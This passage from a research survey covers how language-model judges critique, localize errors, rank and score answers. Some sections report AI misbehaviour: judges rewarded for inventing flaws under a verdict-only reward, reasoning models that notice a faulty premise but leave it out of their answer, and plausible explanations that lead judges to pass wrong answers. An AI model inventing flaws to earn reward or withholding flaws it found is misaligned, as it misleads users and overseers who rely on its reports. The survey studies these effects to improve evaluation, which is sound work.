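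A judge may detect that an answer is flawed without identifying a particular flaw. Saunders and colleagues suggest that their models could recognise a labeler's writing style in a summary and guess that this labeler's summaries tend to have flaws. The resulting verdict would be better than chance, but the model would have no specific flaw to report. Similarly, most people can tell at a glance that a photo shows a cat, but would struggle to say exactly why it isn't a dog.

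Saunders and colleagues describe the gap as relevant knowledge that the models "cannot or do not articulate". A better critic could point out a specific false statement in the summary if that is what the knowledge concerns. But the knowledge may be only a correlation between style and quality. Stating that correlation wouldn't help anyone check the summary, and pressing the model for a specific flaw might only lead it to make one up. Their experiment doesn't measure how much of the gap comes from each kind of knowledge. Style can't explain the gap on 3-SAT, though, because the answers there are lists of true and false values.

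People can sometimes check a critique even when their own verdicts are unreliable. Suppose nobody has yet discovered a common type of security hole. Human reviewers will label programs that contain it as safe, and a model trained on those labels will learn to do the same. But the reviewers might recognise the hole if someone showed them how an attack would work. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model could learn to predict which critiques people would confirm, and a critic trained to produce such critiques might find the hole. This works only if the critic finds the hole and people can understand the explanation, and neither is certain.

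### Detecting an error and locating it

Later studies have often tested a narrower part of critique, whether a judge can locate the error in an answer. *C2-Faith* (2026) took chains of reasoning and inserted steps that didn't follow from the earlier ones. All three judges it tested detected the problem in about 80% of the examples, but they were less accurate at locating it, even when the study accepted any step within two of the right one.

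Part of the difficulty may be deciding where an error begins. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), three frontier models looked for the error in the same solutions. They agreed on the exact step in only 51% of cases, and came within two steps of each other in 85%. If a solution makes a bad assumption in step 3 that first produces a wrong number in step 5, a critic could reasonably name either step. This ambiguity explains less of the difficulty in *C2-Faith*, where the experimenters planted the faulty step themselves.

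*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models were worse at locating errors in students' work than at solving the problems, even when they had a correct solution to consult. A corrected version of the student's own work helped more than the standard solution, especially for smaller models. A plausible reason is that the standard solution may use a different method from the student's, so a difference between the two isn't necessarily a mistake.

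The shortfall can almost disappear, though, when the witness is easy to find. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested judges on answers that a model had written from source passages, some of which the experimenters had altered. When a judge reported an error, it cited one of the altered passages 94.0% to 98.5% of the time. The judge only had to find the passage that contradicted the answer, which is much easier than tracing a bad assumption through a proof. These percentages exclude errors that the judges failed to report.

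A judge can point to the right place without knowing that anything is wrong there. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) gave 15 models pairs of medical notes, one with an error and one without. The models often called both notes erroneous. When they did so on one of the test sets, they still cited the sentence with the error about 69% of the time, compared with 12.6% for a random choice. But in 38% of the failed pairs, they cited the relevant sentence in both notes and judged both to be wrong. They seem to have recognised which sentence could contain an error, such as one that names a diagnosis, without being able to tell whether it did. A test that scores only location would count this as a successful critique.

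After finding an error, a model may also have to explain it and correct it, and performance can drop at each step. *MolErr2Fix* (2025) tested these abilities separately on descriptions of molecules. The best model, o4-mini, gave explanations that matched the meaning of the experts' about 43% of the time. On two types of error that involve counting atoms or numbering positions, fewer than 4% of its corrections matched the experts'.

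*RealCritic* (2025) measures a critique by whether it leads to a correct answer, not by its explanation. When every solution in the test was wrong, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 85% of the solutions to grade-school problems in GSM8K, but only 19% of those to olympiad problems. This is a practical test, but it doesn't isolate critique, because a model can ignore the flawed solution and solve the problem from scratch, or identify the error correctly and then fail to finish the problem.

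Training a model to write critiques also seems to improve its discrimination somewhat, and training discrimination directly can improve it further. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a critic on programming tasks and tested it on JudgeBench, a discrimination benchmark that also covers mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. The critic scored 64.3%, competitive with stronger models. *Critique-RL* (2025) added a separate reward for discrimination and reports that discrimination improved significantly.

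### Flaws that models notice but don't report

Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before giving a final answer, sometimes identify a flaw in that reasoning text but never tell the user about it. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) gave models problems with faulty premises. One problem included conflicting figures for how much yarn Maria used, a quarter of a skein and 182 yards. DeepSeek-R1 noted the conflict while reasoning, chose an interpretation and gave an answer that didn't mention the conflict.

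*RPCBench* (2026) measured how often reasoning models identify a faulty premise in a user's request for recommendations but don't point it out in their answer. Seven models identified the fault while reasoning in about 24,600 responses, and the final answer didn't point it out in 27% of these. The rate ranged from 12% to 73% across the study's four groups of error.

In these cases the critique is already in the reasoning, where an overseer who can read it will find it, so they don't show an inability to explain. The critiques also concern flaws in the question rather than in the answer, which makes them unreported ill-posedness claims in the terms of Marro and colleagues.

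Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, found a stranger case, in which the model doesn't mention the flaw in its reasoning either. They planted an arithmetic mistake, such as 3 + 4 = 6, in a model's reasoning and let the model continue. In that example, the model's reasoning reached $20 without acknowledging or correcting the mistake, but its final answer was $18, the correct figure.

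On GSM8K problems, three models based on DeepSeek-R1 recovered silently like this in 55% to 78% of cases, and corrected the mistake openly in fewer than 6%. On harder problems from MATH, they recovered silently in 41% to 59% of cases. Qwen3-4B corrected the mistake openly much more often, in 43% of the GSM8K cases and 82% of the MATH cases, and recovered silently in 20% and 11%. Silent recovery therefore isn't inevitable in reasoning models, though the experiment doesn't show which difference between the models is responsible.

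The models also recovered on new problems that Phan and colleagues created, which suggests they weren't just remembering answers to the two public problem sets. Silent recovery persisted when Phan and colleagues hid the question, so the models probably weren't just ignoring their reasoning and solving the problem again. These results don't entirely settle whether the models detected the mistake. A model that sees 3 + 4 = 6 in its reasoning could recompute the sum while writing the final answer and get 7, without noticing that the earlier result was wrong.

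Phan and colleagues looked for more direct evidence inside the models. They averaged the internal activations from runs with silent recovery, subtracted the average for ordinary correct runs, and called the difference a "critique vector". When they added this vector to the activations in a separate test, the models found about 5% more of the errors in ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions. When they subtracted it, the models found fewer. Adding the vector also made some models reject a few more correct solutions, so part of the effect may be a greater readiness to report errors. However, the score that combines performance on correct and incorrect solutions still rose. The vector seems to capture something related to error detection, although the improvement is small compared with the rates of silent recovery.

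Silent recovery was also rare when the models made their own mistakes. R1-8B, the smallest of the DeepSeek models, recovered silently in 1.9% of its GSM8K responses, and in all other cases the rate was below 1%. These rates are low partly because the reasoning was usually right. But even among R1-8B's GSM8K responses with wrong reasoning, only about 11% ended in a right answer. A model can easily correct a planted mistake such as 3 + 4 = 6, whereas its own mistakes probably more often involve something it hasn't learned. The high recovery rates therefore don't mean that models usually detect the errors in their answers without reporting them.

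## Right verdicts with wrong reasons

A judge can reject a wrong answer for a false reason. In the counting example, a judge who believes the false objection that Answer B leaves out 1,000 will still be right to reject B. A test that compares only verdicts would mark this judge correct.

The critique-discrimination gap arises when a judge can detect a flaw but can't state it. If a developer rewards such a judge only for correct verdicts, the reward doesn't encourage it to report that it can't state the flaw, and it may invent one instead.

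### A reward that ignores the reasons

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to write and check mathematical proofs. Developers often train models on mathematics by rewarding correct final answers. But a proof may have no final answer to compare, so a model learning to write proofs needs a judge that can follow the argument.

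To train the judge, the team collected 17,503 contest problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians then scored a random sample. They gave 1 to complete and rigorous proofs, 0.5 to generally sound proofs with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to proofs with a fatal error or a serious gap. The judge had to list the problems it found in a proof and then give a score on the same scale. Its reward was

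format × (1 − |judge's score − experts' score|),

where format is 1 if the response has both parts in the required form, and 0 otherwise.

The reward in this formula does not depend on whether the listed problems exist. If the experts gave a proof 0, a judge that also gives it 0 earns the full reward, whether it found the fatal error or made one up. A judge that misses the fatal error, finds a real but minor one and gives the proof 0.5 earns only half the reward, so the formula can even favour judges that invent errors.

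A judge may also be able to guess a score without following the proof. Shao and colleagues mention that the model that wrote the proofs tended to produce short ones with mistakes, so they had it revise its work several times. If some of this pattern remained, a judge could learn that short proofs usually deserve low scores, and would still have to list problems to support the score. This example is hypothetical, but the reward would not discourage such guessing.

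To fix this, the team added a check on the critiques. Mathematicians rated a set of the judge's critiques, and the team trained a second model, called a meta-verifier, to predict the ratings. A critique gets 1 if all the flaws it states are real, the score it gives fits those flaws, and it contains no misstatements. It gets 0 if all the flaws are unfounded, and 0.5 otherwise. The team then multiplied the judge's reward by the predicted rating.

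The table shows what a judge would earn for a proof that the experts gave 0, assuming that the meta-verifier rates every critique correctly.

| Judge's response | Judge's score | Reward without the critique check | Rating of the critique | Reward with the critique check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the fatal error | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Finds the fatal error and invents another | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
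| Invents a fatal error | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Finds only a real minor error | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Finds nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The rating in the last row is 1 because the instructions tell the meta-verifier to treat a critique without complaints as reasonable, even if the proof has obvious errors. The rating therefore penalizes invented flaws but not missed ones, which only the score can penalize. If a proof has three fatal errors, a judge that identifies only one of them can still receive the full reward.

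On proofs set aside for validation, the average rating of the judge's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained as accurate as before. Each critique was rated 0, 0.5 or 1, so an average of 0.85 means that 15% to 30% of the ratings were below 1, and an average of 0.96 means that 4% to 8% were.

However, these ratings came from the meta-verifier, and the team had trained the judge to get high ratings from it. Part of the improvement may therefore come from critiques that get higher ratings without being more accurate. New ratings by mathematicians would be better evidence.

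### Naming the same error as an expert

*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares judges' reasons with those of human experts. It uses 888 model-written proofs for problems from undergraduate courses up to doctoral qualifying exams. For each invalid proof, experts recorded the first fatal error, any minor errors before it, and an explanation. The experts had to read the whole proof because the first error is often a slip that doesn't affect the conclusion.

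One of the proofs is meant to show that a circle has the shortest perimeter of all curves that enclose a given area. Step 5 mixes up two sign conventions, which is easy to fix. The fatal error is in step 9, which concludes that the circle is the shortest curve without showing that a shortest curve exists. The earlier steps show only that any such curve must be a circle. A judge that rejects the proof because of step 5 gives the right verdict for the wrong reason, since the proof would still be invalid with the signs corrected.

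Each judge had to give a verdict and explain it. Another language model then compared the explanation with the experts' notes, and its gradings agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time. To match, a judge had to point to the same step for essentially the same reason. The grades were:

- 1 for the right verdict and all the relevant errors, with no significant false complaints;
- 0.75 for finding the fatal error but missing minor ones or adding a few unfounded complaints;
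- 0.5 for the right verdict with a poor match;
- 0 for the wrong verdict.

A judge that cites only the sign error in step 5 would get 0.5.

| Judge | Invalid proofs rejected | Score after error matching |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 35.0% |
| Average of all 11 judges | 57.5% | 45.2% |

Error matching lowered the average by 12.3 points. Balanced F1, which combines performance on valid and invalid proofs, fell by 9.0 points. Claude Opus 4.8 lost little because it rejected few invalid proofs, and when it did reject one, its reasons usually matched the experts'.

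A poor match still earns half the credit, so the 12.3 points are not the share of rejections with wrong reasons. If the published figures are averages of the grades, between 43% and 86% of the correct rejections fell short of a full match. The share would be 43% if all of these were poor matches, and 86% if they all identified the main problem and had only smaller faults.

The comparison may also underrate some judges. It treats the experts' notes as complete, so a judge gets no credit for finding a real error that the experts missed. Experts and judges could also reasonably disagree about which step an error begins in.

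Almost all of the drop comes from invalid proofs, because a valid proof has no errors to match. A judge that accepts a valid proof without understanding it gets full credit. Shao and colleagues' meta-verifier likewise ignores a critique's positive comments about a proof. Neither method shows whether a judge accepted a proof for good reasons.

A judge can also make an accurate observation and reach the wrong verdict. Kong and colleagues looked at 95 cases in which GPT-5.5 rejected a valid proof. In 94 of them, the model was too strict, often treating a conventional omission, an equivalent formulation or a harmless choice of notation as a serious error. Such an omission may be real, but it doesn't make the proof invalid.

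Training a judge to give better reasons has not clearly improved its verdicts. Kong and colleagues trained one version of a judge on verdicts alone and another with an added reward for matching the experts' reasons. On 94 held-out proofs, the first rejected 67.3% of the invalid proofs and the second 72.1%, while both accepted about 66% of the valid ones. With so few proofs, the difference is only a handful of verdicts. Shao and colleagues saw no comparable gain in the accuracy of their judge's scores.

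### Correct labels on single steps

Judges that mark every step of a solution can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, had a model check solutions to mathematics problems and then criticise its own checks. In their instructions, they warned of several kinds of mistake, including "Correct label but incorrect or incomplete mathematical explanation". They did not measure how common this mistake is.

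Another of their prompts includes a sample check with a right verdict and a wrong reason. A student works out how much to invest at 7% interest, compounded quarterly, to have $60,000 after five years. In step 4, the student calculates 1.0175²⁰ as 1.419067, and the check correctly marks this as wrong. In step 5, the student divides 60,000 by this number and gets about 42,354. The check marks this step as wrong too, because the mistake from step 4 carries over. But 60,000 divided by 1.419067 is about 42,281, so the student also divided incorrectly. The label for step 5 is correct, but the explanation leaves out the only new error in that step.

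Voting among several checks doesn't necessarily solve this. In Rahman and colleagues' most successful method, a model checked each solution 16 times. The researchers found the majority label for each step, then picked at random one of the checks whose labels all matched the majority. Because the vote ignored the explanations, a check with correct labels and a bad explanation could end up in the training data. They evaluated the trained judges on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the earliest wrong step, so the results don't show whether the explanations were right.

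Giving a judge the correct final answer can make its explanations worse. When Rahman and colleagues did this, the judge tended to mark flawed steps as correct if the solution reached that answer, and sound steps as incorrect if it didn't. Knowing the answer makes the overall verdict easier, but it can lead the judge to infer the quality of each step from the outcome.

### Explanations that change the verdict

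The explanation that comes with an answer can also influence the verdict. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* with 14 models that can read both text and images. Each model judged proposed answers to questions about images, such as charts or medical scans. There were 84 right answers and 96 wrong ones.

The judges first assessed the answers alone, then the same answers with one of three kinds of explanation: a plain justification, reasoning a model had written along with the answer, or a text using one of 41 persuasion techniques. On average, the judges' rate of rejecting wrong answers fell by 12.7 percentage points with the plain justifications, 13.8 with the reasoning and 12.5 with the persuasive texts, but their overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%.

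The counts show how this is possible. They are averages over the 14 judges, calculated from the published rates and rounded to whole answers.

| | No explanation | Plain justification | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected (of 96) | 41 | 29 | −12 |
| Right answers accepted (of 84) | 64 | 73 | +9 |
| Correct verdicts (of 180) | 105 | 102 | −3 |

The judges passed 12 more wrong answers but also 9 more right ones, so the two changes nearly cancel out in their accuracy. In signal detection terms, the judges lowered their threshold for passing an answer by about 0.4 standard deviations, while their average ability to tell right answers from wrong ones showed no clear change.

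The cancellation depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. At the same error rates, adding plain justifications would raise accuracy by about 8 points if nine in ten answers were right, and lower it by about 10 points if nine in ten were wrong. A developer who looked only at accuracy could therefore conclude that explanations help judges, hurt them or make little difference, depending on the test set.

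The content of the explanations seems to matter more than their presence. Judges were slightly more likely to reject answers accompanied by generic text that could fit any answer, and much more likely to reject those with an explanation taken from a different question. Justifications that used persuasion techniques had about the same effect as plain ones.

Judges that had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect" accepted the same answer in 36% to 39% of cases after reading a plausible explanation, compared with 10% after reading generic text. Cai and colleagues also tested easy questions, which the judges themselves answered correctly 93% of the time. On these questions, persuasive explanations for deliberately wrong answers reduced the rejection rate from 84% to 77%.

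Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were exceptions. Both rejected more wrong answers when they had an explanation, and Luna became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Cai and colleagues ran the commercial models with little or no reasoning, which may have made some of them easier to mislead. But the effect persisted in a separate test where judges reasoned before giving a verdict. Telling judges to be conservative, or to answer the question themselves first, helped on average but not for every model.

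Hiding the explanation from the judge would remove this influence, but that only works when the judge needs to check just the answer. It wouldn't work for a proof, because the judge has to check the explanation itself.

### When the reason matters

A wrong reason does the most obvious damage when someone uses it to revise an answer. For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues' system keeps a pool of proofs and has a judge write 64 critiques of each. It pairs each of the best proofs with eight of its critiques, preferably ones that report problems, and rewrites the proof in response. An invented flaw could lead the system to change a sound step and leave the real error in place. The system stops when a proof passes all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds. For that decision, it needs only the judge's verdicts.

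Reasons also matter when someone has to justify a decision. If an examiner fails a student for an error that isn't in the answer, the student can appeal and show that the stated reason is false, even if the answer contains a different error. The examiner must then find the real error or withdraw a mark that was correct.

A wrong reason can also be a sign that a judge will fail on unfamiliar cases. Suppose a judge rejects proofs mainly because they are short. Its verdicts may be accurate as long as the short proofs come from a careless writer, but it will also reject short, correct proofs from a better writer. Its accuracy on the first writer's proofs wouldn't reveal this problem, but its critiques might, because they would name flaws that aren't there. The studies by Shao and Kong and their colleagues don't test this directly, so it remains an argument for checking reasons rather than an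 experimental result.

A bare verdict is enough when the only decision is whether to keep or discard an answer and the judge has been reliable on similar answers. Someone sorting a hundred attempts at the counting problem, for example, needs only the brute-force count.

Checking a judge's reasons can be useful even when only its verdicts or scores are needed. In the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues replaced the mathematicians' scores with automatic ones. The judge wrote several critiques of each proof, and the meta-verifier checked the flaws it reported. If enough of the critiques with the lowest score held up, the proof received that score. If no critique identified a valid flaw, the proof received 1. The team discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. They could trust a low score from a fallible judge because the meta-verifier had confirmed the flaws behind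 it. They report that the automatic scores agreed well with expert judgment.

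## Ranking: saying which of two answers is better

A judge ranks two answers by naming the better one. Both may be wrong, as 466 and 533 are in the counting example, or both may be right, as when two people reach 467 but only one explains why the multiples of 15 are subtracted. Someone who learns only which answer is better can't tell these cases apart.

Selection avoids this problem because one option is always right, which also makes it easy to mark. There is often no correct ranking, especially when both answers are good, so researchers instead compare a judge's rankings with people's preferences or check whether the rankings agree with each other.

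### From comparisons to a scale

The statistical theory of comparisons comes from psychology. Thurstone (1927), in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting samples or children's drawings. He observed that people who compare the same two samples repeatedly don't always give the same answer. He proposed that this happens because the impression each sample makes varies from one occasion to the next, as in signal detection theory.

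In Thurstone's simplest case, all the impressions vary independently and by the same amount. The distance between two samples then follows from the earlier formula for choosing between two answers, solved in reverse:

distance = √2 × Φ⁻¹(share of comparisons that the better sample wins),

in standard deviations of a single impression. A sample that wins 76% of the time is 1 unit better, and one that wins half the time is no better at all. If a sample wins every comparison, the order is clear, but the formula gives no finite distance. A perfectly consistent judge would therefore provide an order without a scale.

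Research on language models mostly uses a close relative, the Bradley–Terry model. Ernst Zermelo described it in the 1920s, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) recounts. It gives every answer a strength. For any two answers A and B with strengths *a* and *b*,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *b*))).

Two answers of equal strength each win half the time. An answer wins 73% of comparisons if it leads by 1 in strength, 88% if it leads by 2, and 95% if it leads by 3. Researchers estimate the strengths by finding the values that make the observed results most likely. They can also estimate strengths for whole models, as on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on answers from two anonymous models.

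### Why comparisons can't set a pass mark

The formula uses only the difference between two strengths. An answer with strength 3 beats one with strength 2 in 73% of comparisons, and an answer with strength −7 beats one with strength −8 equally often. If a developer accepts every answer above 0, both answers in the first pair pass and both in the second fail, although the comparisons look the same. The developer can't fix this by collecting more comparisons, because adding the same number to every strength leaves all the predictions unchanged.

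A program that calculates strengths still has to choose a zero point. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes two common conventions. One makes the strengths add up to zero, so zero is the average strength of the answers in the set, and adding ten terrible answers would raise the strengths of all the others. The other gives one chosen answer a strength of zero.

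The second convention can provide a pass mark if the chosen answer's quality is known. Suppose an expert picks an answer that is barely acceptable, and the researchers set its strength to 0. An answer that beats it 73% of the time has a strength of 1 and passes, while one that beats it 27% of the time has a strength of −1 and fails. Researchers can also estimate the strength of an answer that no judge compared directly with the expert's choice, as long as a chain of other comparisons connects the two.

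The pass mark comes from the expert's verdict on one answer, so it is only as accurate as that verdict. It is least reliable for answers close to the mark, where the judge's preference is nearly even. An answer that is barely acceptable for one question also can't serve as the pass mark for another.

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, replace the expert's answer with an option to reject all the answers, and give this option a strength of zero. An answer's strength is then the logarithm of how many times more often people choose it than reject everything, and a positive strength means the answer is acceptable.

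They tested this on model-written film reviews, using a program that rates sentiment instead of human voters. Even with a zero point, the number of unacceptable reviews that passed with best-of-N rose from 104 with one attempt to 210 with 32, because more attempts gave more chances for an unacceptable review to score too high. Applying a stricter bar after each batch of 16 attempts reduced the number to 63.

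People's standards may also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) studies votes from a model arena that lets people answer "both are bad". They did so in 17.0% of votes and declared a tie in another 18.7%. The share of "both are bad" votes has been rising. Measured changes in prompts, models and the website don't fully explain the rise, and the study attributes the rest to the voters. If that is right, an answer can drop below a pass mark based on such votes without getting worse.

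It is unclear whether the distances on these scales mean anything. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) questions whether there is any true score beyond the order when comparisons are the only evidence. Thurstone called his own scale "at best an artificial construct".

### Cycles and ties

Giving each answer a single strength assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that if the first answer is better than the second and the second is better than the third, the first is better than the third. The Bradley–Terry model also requires a stricter condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If the first answer beats the second at least half the time, and the second beats the third at least half the time, the first must beat the third at least as often as the higher of those two rates. For example, if both rates are 73%, the first answer beats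 the third 88% of the time under the model.

Reasonable criteria can violate this. Suppose a judge prefers whichever answer is better on at least two of three qualities.

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | best | middle | worst |
| Second | middle | worst | best |
| Third | worst | best | middle |

The first answer beats the second on accuracy and clarity, the second beats the third on accuracy and brevity, and the third beats the first on clarity and brevity. These results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so no set of strengths can reproduce them. In a knockout tournament between these three, the answer that sits out the first round always wins.

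Neither Thurstone's law nor the basic Bradley–Terry model allows ties. Chatbot Arena's developers counted a tie as half a win for each side, according to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024). Other models make ties more likely as strengths get closer. In Rao and Kupper's model, if equally strong answers tie a third of the time, answers whose strengths differ by 2 tie about 15% of the time. A tie is then evidence that two answers are close in strength, but they may be both excellent or both terrible.

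A draw between two answers may not be good evidence about the models that wrote them. Arena rating systems respond to a draw by lowering the higher rating and raising the lower one, as *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) explains. But two models of very different ability may draw because the question was easy.

Ties can also break transitivity. A judge may see no difference between the first and second answers, or between the second and third, but still prefer the first to the third, because two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

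### Measuring incoherent preferences

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested judges without knowing the correct ranking. They collected 650 questions with six answers each, which makes 15 pairs per question. Each judge compared every pair twice, once in each order, and could declare a tie.

The first measure is the share of pairs for which swapping the order of the two answers changed the judge's preference. The second is the smallest number of the 30 judgments that would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed. The six answers came from models of very different ability in the easy version of the test, and all from the same model in the hard version.

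| Judge | Order-dependent pairs, easy | Order-dependent pairs, hard | Changes needed, easy | Changes needed, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 2.2 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% | 3.4 | 8.9 |
| Human annotators | 14.5% | 33.2% | 2.2 | 6.5 |

The human figures aren't quite comparable. Feng and colleagues gave the two orders of each pair to different people, so the figures include disagreement between people as well as the effect of order.

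The second measure also adds less than it seems to, because every order-dependent pair requires at least one change. These changes account for 3.75 of Gemini's 4.1 changes on the hard version and nearly all of its changes on the easy one. The models show little incoherence beyond their sensitivity to order. Some of the remaining incoherence may be harmless, since the measure also penalizes ties that break transitivity in the way just described.

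A judge that always prefers the longer answer would score perfectly on both measures of coherence, as long as no two answers are equally long. In practice, though, more coherent judges do seem to be more accurate. Across 13 models, both measures closely tracked error rates on questions with known preferences.

Feng and colleagues suspect that judges change their criteria from one pair to the next. When a judge first wrote down criteria for a question and then used them for every pair, the share of order-dependent pairs fell by 16.1% and the number of changes needed fell by 11.0%. Most of the inconsistency remained, so changing criteria can explain only part of it. Fixed criteria can also produce cycles, as in the example above, where the judge applies the same three criteria throughout.

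### Unstable verdicts on close pairs

A judge may also change its preference when it repeats the same comparison. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, 29 tasks, each with one answer by GPT-4o-mini and one by GPT-4o. The answers were deliberately close in quality. Each judge compared each pair 50 times and scored each answer 50 times from 1 to 10.

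On average, 13.6% of a judge's comparisons differed from its most common verdict on that pair of answers. For each judge, the share exceeded 20% on eight of the 29 tasks. The mean scores of the two answers differed by an average of only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan concludes that forcing a judge to choose can produce a winner even when the difference between the answers is weak or nonexistent.

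The choices weren't strictly forced, because the instructions allowed a tie, which was GPT-4.1-mini's most common verdict on three tasks. The differences between answers may also have been real despite the small score gaps. The answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, which left little room for the better one to score higher. Individual scores varied by about 0.6 points, so the averages for two equally good answers, scored 50 times each, would differ by only about 0.1. The observed gaps are larger, which suggests some small differences in quality.

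It is also unclear how much of the instability was random. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between trials, but uses "A" both for the answer shown first and for GPT-4o-mini's answer. If the published counts refer to position, a judge that always preferred the same answer would appear to choose at random. If they refer to the answers themselves, so would a judge that always chose the first one shown.

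Setting the judges to their least random mode reduced the average rate of differing verdicts to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Rewording the instructions changed the most common verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

### How much close pairs matter

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that such results make judges look worse than they are. In the Bradley–Terry model, two answers with nearly equal strengths should each win about half the time, so inconsistent verdicts are expected. An answer whose strength is 3 higher should lose about 5% of the time, so a loss is much stronger evidence that the judge is wrong. Reversing a verdict changes the logarithm of its probability by the difference between the two strengths, which is nearly zero for a close pair.

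The first experiment simulated judges that agreed with human preferences exactly 60% of the time and differed only in where their errors fell. Judges whose errors were mostly on close pairs recovered the overall order much better than those whose errors were mostly on distant pairs.

They then had six small models rank 200 school texts by how easy they were to understand, and 200 student essays by quality. Each model compared pairs of texts in both orders, and Brocai and Becker checked the resulting ranking against human ratings. The table shows how well different measures of consistency predicted the accuracy of the ranking across the 12 combinations of model and text collection. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction.

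| Measure of the judge | Correlation with ranking accuracy |
|---|---|
| Consistency on all pairs | 0.56 |
| Consistency on the closest pairs | 0.25 |
| Consistency on the most distant pairs | 0.90 |

Only the last correlation was statistically significant. On the school texts, Gemma-3-4B chose the same text after the two were swapped in only 22% of pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet its ranking was nearly as accurate, with a correlation to the human ranking of 0.68, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5.4-nano.

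This is a good objection to Yagubyan's conclusion that a benchmark of 100 questions, each judged once, would contain about 14 incorrect outcomes. If two answers are about equally good, neither verdict is clearly incorrect. Changes in opposite directions also partly cancel out in the total. If the verdicts vary independently at Yagubyan's average rate, a model's total wins would typically change by only about three between runs.

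The reply works less well for biases that don't cancel out. Whenever Gemma-3-4B was inconsistent on the school texts, it chose the text it saw first. Brocai and Becker used both orders, so these verdicts became ties and did little damage. With only one order, the same bias would have produced false wins. Repetition doesn't remove the effect of the instructions' wording either, because a judge can give the same verdict 50 times under one set of instructions and the opposite verdict under another.

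Distant pairs also aren't always available. A leaderboard of the best models consists mostly of close pairs, as do one model's attempts at the same question. Brocai and Becker acknowledge that close pairs will matter more as judges improve and tasks get harder. Their evidence is fairly narrow, and 12 data points are too few to rule out that overall consistency predicts accuracy moderately well.

Voters do show a consistent preference between some close pairs. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. They attribute this to voters comparing near-copies on the few details that differ. Correcting for the effect barely changed the order of the leaderboard, which fits Brocai and Becker's argument, but the correction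 matters to a developer who wants to know whether a new version is better than the old one.

Two answers can also be close in overall quality even though only one is right, as with 467 and 466. Ranking such a pair wrongly can matter a great deal.

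## Scoring: saying how good an answer is

Scoring is more demanding than ranking, because the same number should mean the same quality across questions, judges and days.

A scale is the range of possible scores together with what they mean. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) asks judges for a whole number from 0 to 100 and describes what the scores in each fifth of the range mean. Comparisons don't need such descriptions, but *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) had to add them when it replaced comparisons with separate ratings from 0 to 10. It also had to push the model to use the whole scale, because the ratings otherwise clustered between 5 and 7.

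A rubric is a set of rules for awarding points. For the counting question, it might give 4 points for finding 333 and 200, 4 for subtracting the overlap and 2 for the right result. Answer A then gets 10, C gets 8 and B gets 4. The rubrics for proofs in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) run from 0 to 7, with checkpoints, deductions and items that earn nothing. The judge is instructed to treat the rubric as guidance, since a valid proof may use a different approach.

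A judge is calibrated if its scores match the true quality of the answers on average. If a score is meant to be the chance that an answer is right, 70% of the answers scored 0.7 should be right. *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025) tested a model whose scores carried almost no information, because about 50% of the answers were right at every score. Calibration can also mean correcting scores afterwards. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) describes methods that leave the judge unchanged and use a small set of human-marked answers to convert its scores to the human scale.

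Scores can be converted into a ranking by sorting them, and into verdicts by applying a threshold, which is the score an answer needs to pass (like the criterion in signal detection theory). In principle, this makes the other judgments unnecessary, but both conversions can fail in practice.

### From scores to verdicts

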